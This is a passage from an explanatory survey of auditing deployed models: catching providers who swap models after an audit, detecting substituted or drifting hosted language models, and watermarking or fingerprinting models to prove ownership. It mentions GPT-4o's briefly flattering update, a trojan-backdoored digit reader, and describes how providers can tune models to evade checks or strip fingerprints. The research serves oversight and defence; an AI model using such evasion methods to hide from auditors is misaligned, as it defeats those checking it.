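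The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Every model in every round, including all the replacements, favoured elite graduates. An old certificate may therefore still describe the kind of bias to expect after its figures are out of date. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less than they promised in both cases that could be checked. New York City, by comparison, accepts a hiring audit for up to a year.

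A rule against changing the model after the audit would solve this, but a lender may need to retrain its model when the economy turns. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) criticise manipulation-proof auditing on these grounds, arguing that an audit that fixes enough answers to determine the model rules out any meaningful update. They propose that the provider declare the type of model it intends to move to. The auditor would then estimate the current model's fairness gap and identify models of the new type with the same gap, and the provider could choose among them.

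In Ajarra and Basu's tests, the original was a logistic regression and the replacements were neural networks or random forests (collections of decision trees). With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on student records. More flexible types of model require more cases, and Ajarra and Basu prove that the method can't work for types with unlimited flexibility. The method also preserves only the gap, so a replacement can refuse different people than the original did. The guarantee doesn't apply if the provider declares one type of model and installs another.

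### Repeat audits and secret audit sets

An auditor who resubmits the original 400 forms to the lender in the worked example will find nothing wrong. A fresh random sample of 200 men and 200 women would show a gap of about 0.60, give or take 0.08. Repeat audits therefore need new inputs and should preferably be unannounced, because a provider with notice could reinstall the approved model for the day. Verma and colleagues leave open how valuable repeated audits are.

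Facchini recommends re-auditing whenever the model changes instead of once a year, and requiring every answer to carry a record of the version that produced it. This would catch updates that the provider reports honestly. The auditor still needs unannounced checks, or one of the methods for detecting a switch from outside, to catch changes that the provider hides.

A repeat audit should also cover more than the original measure. When a successor replaced DeepSeek's model, the extra money for funded elite graduates fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the difference in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amount of money would have seen an improvement and missed the growing difference in who got funded.

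Even measuring whether a gap has grown is hard. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that run the old and new models on the same people. If the auditor measures only the size of a gap and not which group it favours, sampling noise makes small gaps look larger than they are. Suppose the old model gives 50% of each of two groups a favourable answer, and the new one raises one group's rate to 55%, so the gap grows by 5 points. With 500 people in the favoured group and 2,000 in the other, noise gives the old model an apparent gap of about 2 points on average, so the measured increase averages only about 3. Averaging over ten such audits reduces the random variation but not this underestimate.

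The choice of statistical method can even make an increase in the gap look like a reduction. Ceross and Zhu applied two standard ways of calculating the interval around the result to the same set of 2,000 simulated audits. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43, the audit wrongly found that the gap had shrunk. Even a real reduction can be bad if it comes from serving the better-treated group worse, as Meta's housing settlement allowed.

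Keeping the audited forms secret helps because the provider can avoid changing those answers only if it knows which ones they are. Suppose the auditor had submitted the 400 forms through the lender's ordinary website, unrecognised and chosen at random. A lender that later changed 550 of its 2,000 answers would change about 27.5% of the audited ones. An auditor who resubmitted ten of the forms would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one different answer. If the lender changed only 100 answers, enough to raise the gap from 0.05 to 0.15, the auditor would need to resubmit about 60 forms for a 95% chance.

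Hiding the audit set within an agreed list helps much less here. Under the protocol from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the lender still knows all 2,000 candidate applications, so it can store its answers to them and change how it treats everyone else. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year could change about 98% of its decisions this way.

As with control queries, a different answer may just be the result of honest retraining. But it means the system is no longer the one the auditor measured, and only a new audit can show whether the gap is still within the tolerance.

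## How can an outsider tell that a served model has been changed or replaced?

Most old loan applications are of little use to an auditor who resubmits them to find out whether a lender has changed its model. The old model and any replacement would probably both approve someone with a high income and no debts. Borderline applications are much more informative. Suppose the lender approves everyone who earns more than £31,000, then raises the cut-off to £31,200. Only applicants who earn between those two figures get a different answer. A random sample could easily include none of them, but a single application with an income of £31,100 would reveal the change.

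*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) presents a tampering check for neural networks. The checker picks inputs, called markers, for which the model's answer is likely to change if anyone alters its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The checker keeps the markers secret and resubmits them later, and one different answer is enough to show that the model has changed. The method uses only the model's final answer, such as "approve" or "refuse", and not its confidence in that answer.

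### Choosing inputs that flip easily

Le Merrer and Trédan worked with image classifiers and compared four kinds of marker:

- **Ordinary images**, which the checker picks at random from a test set. These served as the baseline.
- **Random pixels**, where a coin toss makes each pixel black or white. Such images look nothing like the training data, so training did little to fix the classifier's answers to them, and a small change to the weights can alter those answers.
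- **Weight-sensitive images**. The checker adds a small random number to every weight in a copy of the model, and keeps the test images whose labels change.
- **Boundary images**. The checker alters a test image very slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error, until its label flips. The image now lies just past the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another. A small movement of the boundary can flip it back.

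The experiments tested 100 markers of each kind on three small networks that read handwritten digits. The changes to be detected included storing the weights at lower precision, setting small weights to zero and briefly retraining on new images. None of these changes lowered a network's accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points, so customers would hardly have noticed them.

Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images changed label. Boundary images did best on average, and in one network 79% of them changed label after its small weights were removed. Images of random pixels came second. Weight-sensitive images were less consistent. Half of them changed label when one network was retrained, but they did poorly on a network with a different design.

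The boundary and weight-sensitive methods need the original weights, so they suit a company checking its own model on a customer's device, or an auditor who received the model file. An outsider with black-box access can instead send the model random-pixel images and record its answers on the day of the audit for later comparison.

### How many markers does a check need?

Let p be the chance that a given marker flips after a change, and suppose that markers flip independently. As with the clean runs discussed earlier, the chance that none of s markers flips is (1 − p)ˢ. To detect the change with confidence c, the checker needs

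1 − (1 − p)ˢ ≥ c

Rearranging and taking logarithms, which are negative here and so reverse the inequality, gives

s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, the checker needs 7 queries if each marker flips half the time, and 459 if it flips 1% of the time. (*TamperNN* rounds these down to 6 and 458, which fall just short of 99%.)

In one experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan tested a digit reader with a trojan, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a secret trigger. The trojan changed the model's answers to about 46% of random-pixel markers but only 5% of ordinary images. By the formula, ten random-pixel markers would catch the trojan 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images.

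The formula is less reliable when the checker doesn't know what change to expect, because p depends on the change. The markers also may not flip independently. If all ten lie close together on the boundary, they will tend to flip together or not at all, and ten queries may then be little more likely to detect a change than one.

Some changes are too small for any of these markers to detect. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only a model's smallest weights to zero, they could not find any input whose label had changed. A slightly stronger version of this change reduced accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and 100 markers still failed to detect it. If two models give the same answer to every possible input, no outside test can tell them apart, and a lender's applicants would get the same decisions from either.

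This kind of check gives no false alarms if the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. The checker recorded that answer, so a different answer can only come from a change in the system, honest or not. The answer to a marker extremely close to the boundary could flip even if the lender only moved the same model to a chip that rounds numbers differently. Such variation is a minor complication for a credit model but the main difficulty for a language model.

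### Why an unchanged language model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, then picks one at random with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Different answers to the same prompt are therefore normal.

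Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the top-scoring token, removes most, but not all, of this variation. Hosts process many customers' requests together and spread them over different chips, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The probabilities it returned for the first token of its reply kept fluctuating around their averages.

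Hosts also choose different settings. One may add its own system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), and another may make repeated words less likely. These choices change the model's output even though the weights are the same, and customers often don't know about them.

A checker can't treat one changed answer as proof that the model has been changed or replaced. They need a statistical test, which will have a false alarm rate, and they have to decide which differences an honest host is allowed.

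### Comparing two collections of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In their main experiments, the checker gives 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to both a trusted copy of the model and the service under test, and asks each to continue every fragment about ten times.

The test then measures similarity by counting the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. The distance between the collections is

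similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

In an invented example, two texts from the trusted copy match at 30% of positions on average, two from the service match at 34%, and a text from the trusted copy matches one from the service at 28%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If both collections came from the same source, all three similarities would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

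To check whether chance could explain a distance of 0.08, the checker can shuffle the texts between the two collections many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker flags the service. This method wrongly flags an unchanged service about 5% of the time.

At that rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models compressed to lower precision or fitted with an output watermark. It detected a mild reduction to 16-bit precision much less often. It detected every swap for an unrelated model and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

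In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Llama models. They compared each service with Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and flagged a service only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the reference, so Perplexity may have used a lower temperature than the researchers requested rather than a different model. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

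The test is sensitive enough to flag a host that adds a system prompt, because the prompt changes the text the model produces. That result is correct if the customer was promised an exact copy of the original service, but it is a false alarm if the test is meant to check only whether the host runs the advertised model.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, first released in May 2026) uses questions about obscure facts to look for answers that stay the same when settings change for legitimate reasons. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, so those questions don't tell models apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answer varies each time. The method uses questions in between, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently. An example might be a question about the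 year a small railway station opened.

The audit has three stages:

1. The auditor asks the official service to propose obscure numerical facts, turns them into questions, and keeps those that it answers consistently when the wording or settings vary.
2. The auditor asks the official service these questions again and counts how often it contradicts its recorded answers.
3. The auditor sends the questions to the suspect service and flags it if it contradicts the recorded answers significantly more often.

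In tests on four models, each model repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Whether an answer is correct doesn't matter.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditor had 224 questions, and the official service contradicted itself on about three of them (1.3%). Because a rate based on so few contradictions is imprecise, Fang and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval, about 4.4%, as the error rate for an honest service. Under their rule, a suspect service that answers all 224 questions fails if it contradicts at least 16 recorded answers (7.1%).

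The researchers tried this on 16 commercial models, swapping each for others in the same or a lower price band. The test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with no substitution. With only 16 such trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. In September 2026 they added 28 more, using new questions, and again had no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

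Fang and colleagues also ran five of the models under six sets of honest variations, with different system prompts, temperatures and supporting documents. Their test made no mistakes in 30 honest trials and 60 substitutions. The test from Gao and colleagues also caught every substitution, but flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials. LLMmap, a tool that recognises models from their answers to a fixed set of queries, flagged 19 honest trials and missed 14 substitutions. Fang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt the rival tests, but the adaptations alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

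A service that uses a substitute model for only some requests is harder to catch. Suppose a cheap model contradicts half of the recorded Sonnet answers, and a reseller sends it one request in ten. The overall contradiction rate is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1.3%, or about 6.2%, which is below the 7.1% needed for a flag. A version of the test for mixed traffic sends every question twice. In simulations, the share of requests the substitute had to handle before detection reached 95% ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on how much the two models differed.

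### Finding a few foreign answers in a batch

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for these partial substitutions. The auditor must run a copy of the advertised model, so the test works for models with public weights but not for Claude or GPT. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses the copy to measure how unlikely each answer is.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a 50% probability has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprisal of 4.6. For each position t in an answer, the auditor calculates the actual surprisal sₜ, the average surprisal Hₜ that the model would expect of its own choice, and the variance σₜ² around that average. The score for the whole answer is

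z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The model's own answers should mostly score near zero. A score above 3 means the answer contains words the model would have been very unlikely to generate.

If an honest host uses a higher temperature than expected, all the scores rise. The auditor therefore recalculates them at different temperatures and uses the one that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes most of the shift across the batch, but individual answers from another model still stand out.

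Finally, the auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest hosts with 16 to 19 different settings, finds the count that each would exceed only 5% of the time, and takes the highest. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so the test flags a service with eight or more scores above 3.

The table gives the detection rates when another model wrote 10% of the answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B.

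| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the first row to 62% and 93%. It did not improve detection of the long answers from the developer's platform, which the test almost never caught even when they made up a quarter of the batch. The same previous version was much easier to detect from an outside host, so detection depends on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is.

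Mei and colleagues also adapted the test from Gao and colleagues to allow for the same range of honest settings, and it then detected none of the 10% substitutions. That comparison used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check on Qwen with ten per prompt also detected nothing, even at 25% substitution. Allowing for more kinds of honest behaviour means ignoring more evidence, which leaves little for a test that uses only a batch's average.

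On 26 honest services with fairly conventional settings, the new test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers put hosts in a separate group if they compress the weights to 4-bit precision, say in their documentation that they add a system prompt, or ignore the requested temperature. The test flagged one Qwen host that adds a system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It also flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers when the researchers left repetition penalties and similar options out of the simulated settings.

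### How many resold services fail?

Many people buy access to AI models from resellers because the reseller is cheaper or the official service isn't available in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, and 11 of the 24 (46%) failed an identity test with LLMmap.

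The resellers' motive to save money could explain some of the failures, since some premium models gave answers that looked like those of much cheaper ones. A service sold as GPT-4o-mini, for example, matched a small Qwen model. But saving money would not explain why another service sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger and more expensive GPT-4o, or why one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.

The true number of substitutions could be well below 11, because LLMmap sometimes fails honest services. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false alarm rate on six services that they set up themselves, which would produce less than one false failure in 24. Fang and colleagues found false alarms for 5 of 16 commercial models, and at that rate 24 honest services would produce seven or eight failures.

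All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, yet they answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The drop was nearly identical at the three separately run resellers, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but exam scores aren't enough to identify it.

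Fang and colleagues ran their own test on 28 services from six resellers and flagged seven (25%). Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and with a 5% false alarm rate, one or two flags could be due to chance. Six of the seven flagged services were Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study. Seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at only one. This is good circumstantial evidence that saving money explains at least some of the differences.

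These figures can't be combined into an estimate for the whole market, because both teams chose which resellers and models to test and used tests with very different error rates. Readers can reasonably conclude that a buyer can't rely on the advertised name, but not that a quarter or a half of resold models are fake.

### Substitution or drift?

Some changes surprise even the developer. In 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, though the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

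Noticing such drift requires repeated checks, which are expensive with tests that collect hundreds of texts. Chauvin and colleagues instead request a single token and record the probabilities that some services return with it. They estimate that checking a model hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues. In the laboratory, the single-token method could detect one step of further training.

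Researchers monitored 189 services from ten hosts for more than four months, using the probabilities that the services return. They found 2.2 changes a year per service at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. This method can't tell a new model from new software or hardware. It also doesn't work for most services, because only 23% of those the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter return probabilities.

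*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, including Le Merrer and Trédan, 2026) applies the idea of markers to language models. Its method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Such prompts are easy to find by sending random prompts three times each and keeping any that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text.

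If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same one ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But a checker who ran this test every hour would still get about 17 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold than a single audit.

Providers' own labels are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months, they sent identical requests to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. A version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 19% of the answers under any name.

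A change in OpenAI's identifying code doesn't show that the model's weights or answers changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and it may change with the hardware or software. But an auditor still can't use it to confirm that the system in service is the one they tested. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that an audit result loses its value if nobody can establish which system it describes, even when the provider has been honest. This adds a practical problem to the theory of post-audit switching, which assumes that a provider can deliberately change models.

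An outsider can sometimes separate drift from substitution by testing the official service and the reseller at the same time. If both have changed since the last test, the cause is probably an update by the developer. If only the reseller has changed, the change happened there, though it could be a new system prompt or a fault. A match with one particular cheaper model makes substitution more likely, and the lower price gives the reseller a motive, but neither proves intent. Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive" to describe the mismatch between the advertised name and the evidence, not the reseller's state of mind.

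An outsider can't make this comparison with a lender that runs its own model, because there is no other official version. A provider may also tune a new version to pass the checks it expects, which Ristea and Mavroudis call a concealed update. Hoque, Riya and colleagues reported in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (November 2026) that queries highly sensitive to model changes are also easier for a dishonest provider to recognise.

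Stronger evidence usually requires the provider's cooperation. One method uses hardware that attests to the software it is running. Another, proposed by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, uses a secret pattern in the model's reasoning summaries.

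## How can an owner show that a deployed model is theirs?

An owner looking for stolen copies needs inputs whose answers stay the same however a thief modifies the model, but that no unrelated model would give. The owner can build such answers into the model as a watermark, or find ones it already gives and use them as a fingerprint. A tampering check, by contrast, works best with inputs whose answers change after the slightest alteration to the model.

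### Moving the decision boundary

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, proposed a watermark that slightly moves a model's decision boundary around a few chosen inputs. They tried it on networks that read handwritten digits:

1. The owner alters images of digits very slightly, pushing each one towards the boundary. Some images cross it, so that the network now reads a 2 as a 9, and others stop just short.
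2. The owner takes equal numbers of both kinds and retrains the network until it reads all of them correctly. Including images that the network already read correctly stops the boundary from moving more than necessary.
3. The altered images and their correct labels form a key, which the owner keeps secret.
4. If the owner later suspects an online service, they send it the images in the key and count the answers that differ from the recorded labels. A small enough number of mismatches suggests that the service is running the marked network.

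An exact copy would produce no mismatches, but a thief may have altered the network, so the owner has to tolerate some. To set the limit, the researchers assume that an unrelated network is equally likely to get each of these borderline images right or wrong. With 100 images, the chance that such a network produces m or fewer mismatches is

2⁻¹⁰⁰ × Σ C(100, z), summed over z from 0 to m

where C(100, z) is the number of ways to choose z images from 100. The result is 4.4% for m = 41 and 6.7% for m = 42. An owner who accepts a 5% false alarm rate therefore claims the network if fewer than 42 answers differ. With a key of 20 images, the owner claims it if fewer than six differ.

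The assumption behind this limit puts innocent services at risk of false accusation. The recorded labels are the correct ones, so an unrelated network can match them by being good at reading digits. If it had a 70% chance of reading each image correctly, the owner would wrongly accuse it about 99% of the time. In the experiments, some false accusations occurred when the alterations to the images were small. Only the largest alterations tested eliminated them in every case, and these were strong enough to fool unrelated networks too.

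How well the watermark survived depended on the design of the network. Setting 75% of the weights to zero in one network changed fewer than 4 of the 100 answers on average. In another, removing half the weights changed about 60 answers, and the ownership test failed every time, although the network still read 98.7% of ordinary digits correctly. Le Merrer and colleagues argue that a thief without the key can't tell whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked, and that repeated attempts will damage the model. This is a weak deterrent when one attempt removes the watermark and lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

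### Planting answers that nobody would guess

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, watermarked an image classifier by teaching it answers that a model could not work out by being good at its task. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label from the ten the classifier could use, such as "automobile", and trained it on them along with its normal photographs. The marked classifier gave the planted label for all 100 pictures, and an unmarked one gave it for 7. The watermark did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the marked classifier was right 93.8% of the time and the unmarked one 93.4%.

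Random labels give much stronger evidence than frontier stitching does. If an unrelated classifier is in effect guessing among ten labels, it will match 30 or more of the 100 planted answers less than once in ten million tries. An owner can therefore recognise a copy that has lost most of those answers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, did little harm to watermarks included from the start of training. Watermarks added to a finished model were easier to remove. This difference also helps against a thief who plants a second watermark in a stolen model and claims to own it. When the researchers added 100 new pictures to a marked classifier and then retrained it, the classifier kept the original answers but lost many of the new ones.

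The watermark also partly survived when the researchers retrained a classifier for a different task. They took a network that had learned 1,000 kinds of object and retrained it on a ten-label task, which left it unable to output the old labels. When they put its original final layer back, it still gave 24 of its 100 planted labels. An owner who can only send queries to a suspect service can't replace that layer.

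Both schemes assume that the thief copied the model itself. A thief can instead train an imitation on the model's answers, as in a surrogate audit. An imitation trained only on ordinary photographs is unlikely to reproduce the labels of the abstract pictures, because they weren't in its training data. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme called DAWN that addresses this. The owner's service gives false answers to a small fraction of each customer's queries and records them. Anyone who trains a model on those answers copies the watermark into it. But honest customers get false answers too, which would be hard to justify for a model that decides on loans.

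### Asking about the owner's own mistakes

A fingerprint requires no change to the model, so an owner can use one even if the model is already in service. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, divide fingerprinting schemes for image classifiers into three choices:

- **Query choice** is the selection of inputs. An owner can use random images, images near the decision boundary, images the model gets wrong, or many variations of the same image.
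- **Representation** is the way the owner summarises the answers. The simplest summary is a list of them. Another records which inputs get similar answers, and this can still be compared if the thief has changed the labels.
- **Decision** is the rule for judging whether two summaries are suspiciously alike. The owner can measure the distance between them or train a classifier to judge. Either way, the owner needs some unrelated models to learn how much similarity is normal.

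The researchers took apart four published schemes and recombined the parts into about 100 new schemes. They also tested a simple baseline. The owner finds inputs that their own model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. The researchers named this baseline after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

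Suppose the owner's model and an unrelated suspect are both 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs. Where the owner's model is right, the suspect can disagree only by being wrong, and it is wrong on only 10% of all inputs. At least 5% of inputs must therefore be ones where the two disagree and the owner's model is wrong. Since the owner's model is wrong on 10% of inputs in total, the suspect disagrees with at least half of its mistakes. In general, if a is the accuracy of the owner's model, b that of the suspect and d the share of inputs on which they disagree, the chance that one such query clears an unrelated suspect is at least

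(d − (1 − b)) / (1 − a)

Here that is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.10 = 0.5, whereas a random query would clear an unrelated model only 15% of the time. Neither kind of query would clear an exact copy, because it gives the same answers as the original. An unrelated model would repeat ten out of ten of the owner's mistakes at most 0.1% of the time, but it would agree on ten random inputs about 20% of the time.

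The guarantee no longer holds if the two models disagree on 10% or fewer of inputs. This could easily happen in lending, because many of a lender's mistakes are bad luck. Any sensible model would approve an applicant with a good income and no debts, including one who is about to lose their job and default. Two independent credit models would share many such mistakes.

On image classifiers, the baseline did about as well as much more complicated schemes. The table gives detection rates with 100 queries, at a false alarm rate of at most 5%. "Best published" is the highest rate among the four published schemes.

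| How the thief copied or altered the model | Random images | Owner's mistakes | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored at lower precision | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer to a new dataset | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Some weights removed | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Imitation from confidence scores | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Imitation from labels alone | 7% | 46% | 59% |
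| Adversarial imitation from labels | 6% | 92% | 100% |

Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks, the collections of stolen and unrelated models on which researchers compare their schemes, are too easy. The first three rows support this conclusion, since even random images are enough to detect nearly all of those copies. A score of 100% there is therefore weak evidence that a new scheme is good. One of the two benchmarks also favours SAC, a scheme introduced in the same paper, because SAC relies on models' mistakes and the benchmark's stolen and unrelated models differ most clearly in their mistakes.

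The researchers describe their baseline as on par with or better than all the earlier schemes, which is a slight overstatement because SAC beat it on all three kinds of imitation. The more important difference is between these two schemes and IPGuard, which uses images near the decision boundary and detected only 12% of the imitations made from labels alone and 2% of the adversarial ones. An imitation can learn to match a model's outputs on typical inputs, including its typical mistakes, without reproducing the exact position of its boundary. Even the best scheme missed about four in ten imitations made from labels alone, so a failed ownership test is poor evidence that nobody copied the model.

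### How an accuser can frame an innocent model

Most of this research assumes an honest owner and a dishonest suspect. Liu and colleagues instead asked whether a dishonest accuser could claim a model that someone else had trained independently. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six of them.

The attack works because a small alteration to a photograph that makes one classifier give a wrong answer often makes others give the same wrong answer. The accuser trains a few models of their own, finds alterations that fool all of them, and registers the altered photographs and the wrong answers as a watermark or fingerprint. The innocent model then gives many of the registered answers when a judge sends it the photographs.

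In tests with photographs of objects, independent models gave the registered answers 69% to 100% of the time in the schemes that count matches. At the threshold the researchers considered most realistic, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes. They also worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which the researchers had no inside information about. The service gave the registered answer for 68% of the altered faces, above the 59% that the strictest match-counting scheme required in that test. Once the accuser had trained their own models, preparing the photographs took about nine minutes.

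Adi and colleagues had proved that a false claim of this kind would almost certainly fail against their watermark. But the proof assumes that an unrelated model labels abstract pictures at random and rarely mislabels ordinary ones. Photographs chosen because they fool many models break that assumption. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also work against several newer fingerprints, and proposes giving each fingerprint a specific target chosen in advance.

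### Why a claim needs a date and a judge

Even a genuine match shows only that two models are related. If a lender's model repeats all the mistakes of another firm's model, either company may have copied the other. The owner therefore also needs evidence of which model came first.

Before releasing a model, its owner can make a dated commitment by publishing a digest computed from the model and the secret key, like the one in the hidden-audit protocol, somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain. Without a date, anyone with access to a model could search for inputs to which it gives odd answers and present them as a watermark planted years earlier.

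The registration date doesn't stop the attack by Liu and colleagues, because their accuser can register the altered photographs before the innocent model exists. To stop it, a judge must check how the accuser chose the inputs. The judge can train several independent models and send them the same inputs. If the test also identifies those models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who could query the judge's models might design inputs that incriminate the innocent model but not the judge's, so the judge should limit how many disputes anyone can bring.

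A judge could also choose the inputs. For a fingerprint, the judge could wait until a dispute arises. In the mistakes baseline, for example, the judge could collect new photographs, find the ones that the owner's model gets wrong, and send those to the suspect. For a watermark, the judge would have to choose inputs for every model before its owner trained it, although few models would ever be disputed.

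Choosing the threshold is another reason to have a judge. An owner would like a low threshold, to catch heavily altered copies, but that could also flag independent models, so a suspect would like a higher one. Liu and colleagues say the judge should set the threshold before seeing any claim and apply it to everyone.

The judge must also keep the key secret, because a thief who learned which pictures carry the planted labels could retrain the stolen model to label them normally. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets of pictures and revealing one in each dispute, but planting too many makes the model less accurate. They also outline a cryptographic proof that would let the owner show the watermark is present without revealing the key.

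### Ownership tests for language models

Matches are easy to count for an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can word the same reply in many ways. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) calls this the core difficulty and deals with it by restricting the possible answers when scoring the replies. An earlier method, TRAP, looks for a string of characters that makes one particular model reply with a secret number. It can identify that exact model but misses versions that someone has fine-tuned or compressed.

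*SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' replies change when questions are misspelt. The owner sends both models four programming questions and four misspelt versions of each, and repeats every prompt ten times, which gives 200 replies per model. If both models' replies change in similar ways, one model may derive from the other. Of the three choices above, the new idea is in the representation.

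Researchers also plant signals in language models, and often call these fingerprints too. The method in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to answer questions on a chosen subject in a distinctive way. The researchers tested three marked models under 19 conditions each, including further training and deliberate attacks, and recognised the model in all 57 tests. The signal could also pass to a model trained to imitate a marked one, even if the imitator never saw the secret test questions, as long as some of the training data touched on the chosen subject.

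There is much less evidence on false alarms. The test cleared all three unmarked models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. An accused company would care more about the false alarm rate than about the 57 detections.

Planted signals also often fail when the host tries to hide them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes, most of which plant a signal. They assumed that the host has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret queries. Every ownership query failed for eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The attacks left the models nearly as useful to ordinary customers as before.

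These attacks exploit the features that make a signal easy to verify. Some schemes require an exact phrase, so changing the wording slightly defeats them. Others use queries that look like gibberish, which a host can screen out. The paper overstates its results when it says the attacks bypass all ten schemes completely, because only 65% of the queries failed for one scheme. If unrelated models almost never pass that scheme's queries, an owner could still make a strong case from the 35% that worked.

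Earlier claims of robustness may have been correct, but most were based only on tests of what an ordinary user might do, such as fine-tuning a model or adding a system prompt. A method that passes these tests is good enough to find a company that has reused an open model without giving credit, but the tests don't show whether it would work against a thief who expects to be tested.

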